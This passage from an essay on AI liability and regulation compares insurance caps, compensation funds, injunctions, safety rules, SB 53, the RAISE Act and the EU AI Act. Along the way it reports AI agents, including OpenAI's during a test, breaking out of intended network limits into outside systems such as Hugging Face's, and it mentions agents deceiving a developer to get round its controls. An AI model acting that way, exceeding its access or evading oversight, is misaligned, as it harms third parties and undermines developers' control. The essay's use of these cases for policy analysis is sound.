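Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a developer pays, so a higher cap backed by insurance is an improvement. In the example of the possible $1 trillion accident, a developer with $40 billion and no insurance spends $100 million on precautions. If the developer is fully insured up to a $200 billion cap, and the insurer can observe the precautions, the developer spends about $347 million. That is much better but still far below the right amount, $900 million.

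Trout thinks that raising the cap far above $200 billion would mostly make developers do less, without making them more careful. That isn't true in this example, but the example uses an invented relation between care and risk, and no one has measured the real one. A cap would reduce safety only slightly if Trout is right, but if Weil is right, it would remove the incentive to prevent the accidents that matter most.

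### The state as insurer of last resort

Other countries add public money to what operators provide. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* reports that the Paris Convention on nuclear liability sets minimums of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other member states.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover AI risks that private insurers cannot. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run, based on how dangerous the run was.

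The American government once charged nuclear operators a fee for public cover. Trout explains that the fee was flawed because officials calculated it by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so operators could pay less by building a smaller plant but not by running a plant more carefully.

To estimate the risks of AI, Trout would survey experts, including AI developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how many others will give the same one. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. If 30% of experts say a disaster is likely, but on average they predicted that only 10% would, that answer earns a positive score of log(0.3/0.1). Each expert then does best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do so and have no other reason to lie.

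Developers have a reason to lie, since a low estimate means a low fee. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and surveying mostly independent respondents. He accepts that the method needs more testing.

The proposed fee may also repeat the mistake in the nuclear one. Trout recommends basing the fee on the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. His sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount. Two developers who train models of the same size would then pay the same, however careful they were. To avoid this, the survey would have to ask about each developer's precautions. Weil makes a similar objection to AI taxes in general. Although every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, two AI models of the same size can pose very different risks.

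Trout would spend part of the money on safety research. Such research benefits every developer, so each would prefer that the others pay for it. The government would add to the developers' contributions under a formula that favours projects with many supporters. Each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing.

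He considers this better than Weil's punitive damages. Juries' estimates of the risk would be haphazard and vary widely, and the connection between small accidents and large ones might be hard to find. A developer might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than research. Trout's fee would also be due even if there were never a near miss, which is a considerable advantage if such warnings are rare.

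But a government can't pay for human extinction either, as Trout acknowledges. For the worst risks, the fee is therefore a tax and not really an insurance premium. Like any tax on expected harm, it would miss dangers nobody has thought of.

### Compensation funds

A government can pay victims without deciding who was at fault. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and set up a public fund. The fund paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead, and 97% of eligible families used it instead of suing.

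The United States also has a permanent fund for people injured by vaccines. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it prevents. Ramakrishnan cites the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom's finding that protecting vaccine makers from liability revived the market for vaccines.

Neither fund gives anyone much reason to be careful. Taxpayers financed the first, and the vaccine tax is the same whether a product injures one person in a million or ten. A flat levy on AI developers would also give them little reason to be careful, and a levy that varied with their precautions would need the same estimates as Trout's fee.

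A fund helps victims of an uncontemplated harm because they don't have to show that anyone should have foreseen it. But the fund's rules still have to define which injuries qualify, and legislators can overlook some. The vaccine program has a table of recognised injuries, and people whose injury isn't listed must prove that the vaccine caused it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

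Ramakrishnan questions whether a public scheme should cover only injuries caused by AI, since other victims may need help just as much. He thinks legislatures might reasonably consider one as part of much wider reforms if AI transforms the economy. The American government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could pay for a $1 trillion accident over time if the accident left the government and most of the economy intact.

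### Suing before the harm

Kang (2026) asks whether anyone can sue to stop an AI catastrophe before it happens, now that executives say their own technology could threaten humanity. Courts sometimes act before anyone is hurt. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site in Wilsonville and remove the waste. Experts had testified that the ground under the site could sink and the chemicals might leak or explode. The villagers could say what the danger was, how it would arise and whom it would injure.

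Getting a court to stop something because it might destroy the world is much harder. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it could create a black hole. A federal appeals court ruled against Wagner in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm does not entitle anyone to sue. Someone suing an AI developer would have more support for their fear, because they could cite Amodei's own estimate that AI may destroy humanity. They would still have to connect that danger to something this developer was about to do, and show that an order against one developer would help while its rivals carried on.

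An earlier injury may not be enough either. Los Angeles police officers choked Adolph Lyons during a traffic stop, and he asked for a court order restricting chokeholds. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that he could claim damages but could not seek the order, because he hadn't shown that the police were likely to choke him again. In a federal court, Hugging Face might have to show that OpenAI's agents were likely to break in again.

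State courts can be more generous about who may sue, which may help the nonprofit LASST in its California case against OpenAI. LASST can also describe the harm precisely, because it has already happened. A judge can forbid unauthorised access to computers and later decide whether OpenAI obeyed. A plaintiff trying to prevent a harm that nobody has conceived of would have to ask the judge to stop OpenAI from developing the AI system altogether, without being able to say what the system would do.

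## Liability or safety rules in advance

Courts rarely stop an activity before it has hurt anybody, but safety rules often impose precautions in advance. A restaurant needs a fire exit even if it has never had a fire. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares such rules with liability on four points:

- whether the company or the authorities know more about the risk;
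- whether the company could pay for all the harm;
- whether it might escape a lawsuit;
- what each system costs to run.

Liability suits a risk like a homeowner's rotten branch over the pavement. She knows the tree better than any official does, she can pay for a dented car, and the car's owner can easily find her. Regulation works better for a factory whose waste may cause cancer in twenty years, because the factory may have closed by then and the patients may never learn what made them ill. Shavell concludes that the law broadly follows this pattern, leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating major hazards to health and the environment.

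### Applying the tests to superhuman AI

Frontier developers know far more about their models than any government does, which favours liability. A company that expects to pay for harm can choose its own precautions, using test results that officials have never seen. This advantage is smaller for a harm nobody has conceived of, but the developer runs the system and is best placed to look for it. But a government agency can compare companies. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in 2026, and an agency with early reports from both could have warned everyone else.

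The case for regulation is stronger when a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for. OpenAI could probably pay for what its agents did to Hugging Face. But an uninsured developer with $40 billion would do too little to prevent a $1 trillion accident, even if it understood the danger well, because it could lose no more than $40 billion.

The chance that whoever caused the harm will escape a lawsuit is another reason to favour regulation, even for small harms. Victims often don't sue when a harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Hugging Face did not sue even though it knew who had attacked it.

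Liability is often cheaper to run than safety rules, because lawsuits cost money only after someone is hurt, while inspectors are paid every year. The saving is modest for frontier AI, since there are only a handful of companies to inspect. The cost of inspection would matter much more if the rules covered every clinic and shop that uses an AI agent.

These results suggest using liability for harms that developers can pay for and victims can trace, and adding regulation for the rest. More harms would need regulation if AI became superhuman, because a more capable system can do more damage and may be better at hiding what it did.

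### Rules against a harm nobody has listed

Regulators can't write a standard against a danger nobody has thought of, but they have sometimes prevented one by demanding evidence of safety before approving a product. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found the evidence of safety thin and kept asking for more. Her doubts grew when British doctors reported nerve damage in patients. She later asked about use in pregnancy too, though nobody connected the drug with missing and shortened limbs in babies until doctors in West Germany and Australia did in late 1961. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States, where the company had handed out samples without ever winning approval.

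The drug stayed off the American market because its maker had to satisfy the FDA before selling it. The same rule delays useful drugs. It would also come too late for some AI accidents, because an AI system, unlike a drug stored in a laboratory, can do harm before it is sold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during a test.

Several other precautions work without a list of harms, though each has gaps.

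**Limits on access.** Disconnecting an agent's machine from networks prevents any harm that has to travel over one, including harms nobody has imagined. But an agent that can't send messages or reach websites is useless for much of the work customers want, and barriers sometimes fail. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access when they attacked Hugging Face, so a rule limiting access should require developers to test the barrier as well as build it.

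Safety rules could limit what AI systems are capable of. If nobody trains a system that can find unknown software flaws, there is no need to foresee what such a system might do with them. This approach offers the most complete protection but gives up the most benefit, since defenders could use the same skill to repair the flaws. It also depends on measuring capabilities that developers sometimes discover only after release.

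**Monitoring.** It is better for monitoring software to compare an agent's actions with its assigned task than with a list of forbidden acts, which will miss any act not on the list. An agent collecting public health statistics has no reason to open private Medicare files, and a monitor could flag that without predicting what harm might follow. This approach fails when the harm comes from doing the assigned task. The pricing algorithms that learned to overcharge, for example, were doing their assigned task of setting prices.

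**Incident reporting.** When one company reports an unexpected harm, every other company can learn of the danger. The report comes too late for the first victim, and companies have reasons to keep quiet. American aviation reduced this reluctance in the 1970s with a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. AI developers could get similar protection from fines, but protecting them from damages as well would leave victims without compensation.

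A developer can stage a release by starting with a few users, waiting, and then expanding. Suppose 10,000 agents run for three months (30,000 agent-months) without a serious incident. If the true rate were one incident per 10,000 agent-months, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The calculation includes serious incidents of every kind, so nobody has to name them in advance. But if the developer then releases a million agents, a rate just below one in 10,000 would still produce nearly 100 incidents a month. The method also works only if people notice the harm and later users resemble the early ones.

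*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a system under a regulator's supervision so that both can learn from what goes wrong. This gives the regulator some of the knowledge it lacks under Shavell's first test.

Strict liability could lead a developer to take any of these precautions without being told to, if the developer suspects that its AI could cause unforeseen harms and expects to pay for them. Regulation is most useful when either condition is not met.

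### Three views of what liability should do

Kovač thinks governing superhuman AI comes down to finding efficient regulation in advance, because the people responsible for harm may be judgment-proof. He still sees uses for liability, such as making the people behind an AI system answer for its acts, but mostly to support regulation. His argument is much stronger for an accident whose damages exceed any company's wealth than for an intrusion whose damages a rich developer could easily pay.

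Van der Merwe and colleagues would also choose regulation if they could have only one of the two. But they doubted in 2024 that the United States would soon have adequate rules for frontier AI, so they want tort law to fill the gap until then and support the rules afterwards. Courts can judge each accident on its facts while regulators catch up with the technology, and judges spread across fifty states are harder for an industry to capture than one agency.

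Fear of lawsuits can discourage safety research, so they suggest that a statute could require companies to investigate risks and keep records, or treat doing so as evidence of care. Rules that apply to everyone would also restrain the developers that most underestimate their own risks.

Weil wants to rely mainly on liability, with other measures to fill its gaps. A regulator can require practices already known to work, but it is badly placed to make companies discover new ones. A company that has to pay for its risks has a reason to keep looking for better precautions. Weil thinks no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability could guarantee safety.

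Weil expects developers that face liability to adopt most of the obviously worthwhile practices without a regulator's help. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against this, because OpenAI left its monitoring software off during those tests even though it was already subject to ordinary negligence law. Weil could fairly answer that existing law is much weaker than the strict liability he proposes, but a regulator could easily require such a simple precaution.

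Weil's practical position is closer to that of van der Merwe and colleagues than their argument suggests. Weil accepts that developers may be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing their models, and that they may need security rules and direct help from their own government. He also accepts that some harms have no plausible defendant. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its next system injures somebody. No court would make Meta pay, so Weil thinks openly published models may need direct regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest studying strict liability where negligence is hard to prove. The two sides disagree mainly about how well a regulator could do the job, and nobody has yet tested this by running a strict licensing system for frontier AI.

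### What each adds to the other

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) explains why liability or safety rules alone may not be enough. A regulator knows too little about each company's risk to set the right standard, and liability is too weak when companies may avoid a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

Suppose a developer that spends x million dollars on care has an accident with probability 1/(100 + x), as in the earlier examples. A small developer with $10 billion could cause $90 billion of harm and should spend $200 million. A large one with $640 billion could cause $1 trillion of harm and should spend $900 million. The regulator can't tell which is more dangerous, so it has to set one standard for both. The last column is the sum of both developers' spending and the expected harm.

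| Rule | Small developer spends | Large developer spends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $200 million | $900 million | $2.40 billion |
| Strict liability alone | Nothing | $700 million | $2.85 billion |
| Best single standard alone | $638 million | $638 million | $2.75 billion |
| Strict liability and a $200 million standard | $200 million | $700 million | $2.45 billion |
| The same, but compliance is a full defence | $200 million | $200 million | $4.03 billion |

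The combination comes close to the ideal because the standard makes the small developer take care, while the threat of damages makes the large one go well beyond the standard. The regulator doesn't have to set the standard very accurately. Even with a standard of $400 million, twice what it should be, the total would be $2.53 billion, still better than either method alone. Patrick Schmitz showed in 2000 that differences in injurers' wealth can be enough to justify using both. Kovač cites this result, although it doesn't fit well with his claim that the choice comes down to regulation.

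In the last row, the large developer has no financial reason to exceed the minimum. The harm it is expected to cause more than doubles, and the result is worse than having no standard. American courts usually avoid this problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that these courts treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care, but a company that has complied can still be held liable.

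Schwartzstein and Shleifer make a serious argument for giving compliance more weight. When an invention benefits society more than its inventor, they argue, the government may do well to assess firms' risks in advance and set standards accordingly. Compliance should then sometimes rule out tort liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty, because the fear of lawsuits would otherwise keep useful products off the market. Under US federal law, regulatory approval blocks some lawsuits but not others. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred a patient's claims over a catheter that had burst in his artery, because the FDA had approved the device after a detailed review. A year later the Court let a musician keep the damages she had won for losing an arm to a drug injection, although the FDA had approved the drug's label.

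The argument works only if the standard is good. A regulator can examine a catheter well enough to know what it is approving, but nobody can examine a frontier model nearly as thoroughly. Van der Merwe and colleagues also fear that a defence for compliant companies would freeze safety practices while people are still learning what works. A safer compromise would be to protect compliant developers from punitive damages but still make them pay for the harm they cause.

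A safety rule can help a victim sue someone who broke it. Many American courts treat the violation of a safety statute as negligence in itself or as strong evidence of it, but only if the statute was meant to prevent the sort of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but Parliament had required pens to stop disease spreading between animals, so the owner of the sheep could not rely on the breach.

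*Gorris* is a serious obstacle to liability for uncontemplated harm, because a legislature can't have meant to prevent a harm it had never imagined. Legislators could avoid this by stating a statute's purpose broadly, such as protecting the public from any injury caused by an AI agent acting outside its instructions.

### Registration, a regulator and prison

Kovač would add registration of AI systems, a specialist regulator for superhuman AI along the lines of the FDA, and criminal liability.

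Registration mainly addresses Shavell's third test, the chance of escaping a lawsuit. In 1996 Karnow proposed a registry that would certify programs and charge a premium that rose with their intelligence. If website operators refused to deal with uncertified programs, the system would largely enforce itself. But an agent can break into a hospital's computer systems without presenting a certificate, so developers would also have to keep records that let investigators trace an attack back to them.

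A specialist agency could build up knowledge that courts and ordinary ministries lack. But it would have to hire from a small group of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies it regulates or hope to. Courts have the same difficulty with expert witnesses, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, but lobbyists can concentrate their efforts on a single agency.

The threat of prison can deter people who have no money to lose, including the managers of a company heading for bankruptcy. But serious crimes usually require intention, knowledge or at least recklessness, and nobody has those about a harm they never conceived of. Kovač draws on the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who would hold programmers responsible for offences that were a natural and probable consequence of their conduct, even if they didn't know about the offences. That test again depends on whether the harm was foreseeable,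 and the law has been moving away from such doctrines. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled that foreseeing a companion's crime is not enough to make somebody guilty of it, and in 2018 California narrowed its natural and probable consequences doctrine for murder.

An offence of failing to take general precautions avoids this difficulty. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. He had not caused the problem, but he had the authority to make sure somebody dealt with it. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence for AI developers takes a similar approach.

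### The rules of 2025 and 2026

Most of the new laws on frontier AI create safety duties and leave liability to the courts. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies mainly to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Only the attorney general can seek the act's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

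New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. As Kolt notes, both acts refer to models engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. That description covers unforeseen ways of causing these harms, but not a wholly new kind of harm.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A court that followed *Gorris* might therefore say that the act was not meant to prevent the loss of one hospital's records. Near misses can also fall outside the act's reporting duty, because most of the reporting categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack caused none of these, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company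 to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The hospital's lawyer could still use SB 53, because a developer that ignored its own published plan would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful. The plan would be less useful if the developer had promised little, which is possible because the act leaves companies to write much of their own standard.

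The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk have had to test them, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act doesn't give victims a right to damages, and the EU never adopted the AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed.

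The EU's new product liability directive fills part of that gap. A court must presume that a product is defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage the victim suffered. This presumption has the same limit as *Gorris*, and judges will have to decide which of the AI Act's duties trigger it. Compliance protects a manufacturer only if obeying the law caused the defect.

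Two California bills dealt with private oversight. SB 813 would have state-approved independent bodies certify AI developers, and early versions gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. This defence resembles the last row of the table, but private certifiers competing for customers might set an even lower standard. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. It would not change liability directly, but a reliable audit could show a court what the developer knew.

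| Measure | Can a court use its duties? | Does it change liability? | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, as evidence of carelessness | Not directly | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Yes, as evidence of carelessness | Not directly | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Possibly, to presume a defect | Only through the product liability directive | Enforceable since August 2026 |
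| SB 813 | Yes, if certification sets a standard | Yes, in early versions | Stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025 |
| AB 1405 | Mainly through the audits | No | Passed the Assembly in June 2025 |
| White House accord | Perhaps, as evidence of industry practice | No | Signed in September 2026 |

In newer state measures, such as Illinois's SB 315, the provisions that matter most to a victim are any that create or rule out a right to sue, and any that give a defence to companies that comply. A federal law that overrode state rules on AI development could remove the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

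The White House accord is voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can sue to enforce it, but courts often treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of negligence. Following industry practice is weaker evidence that a company took enough care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive forecasts. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

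### When the harm crosses a border

When an AI system causes harm across borders, a court has to decide whether it can hear the case and which country's law applies before it considers care or foreseeability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes how an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He never sued, but even that simple dispute raised both questions. They get harder when several companies are involved. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an openly published American model, patients can sue the local firm, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

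Suing in the developer's own country may not work. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, India's government and many victims sued Union Carbide, the American parent company, in the United States. A federal judge sent the cases to India in 1986 because the evidence and witnesses were there. Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, far less than India had claimed.

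If the hospital wins at home instead, it has to collect from a company whose assets are abroad. A 2019 Hague convention requires countries that join it to enforce some of each other's civil judgments. But its main provision on accidents covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, so lost data would not qualify. The act that directly caused the harm must also have taken place in the country that gave the judgment. Weil would like a treaty under which the United States and China enforce each other's tort judgments, but he doubts that it is feasible.

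Regulators have more leverage over foreign companies that want to sell in their market. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. It is much less clear that the act covers a model that a foreign company uses only in its own tests, even if that model's agents break into a European hospital.
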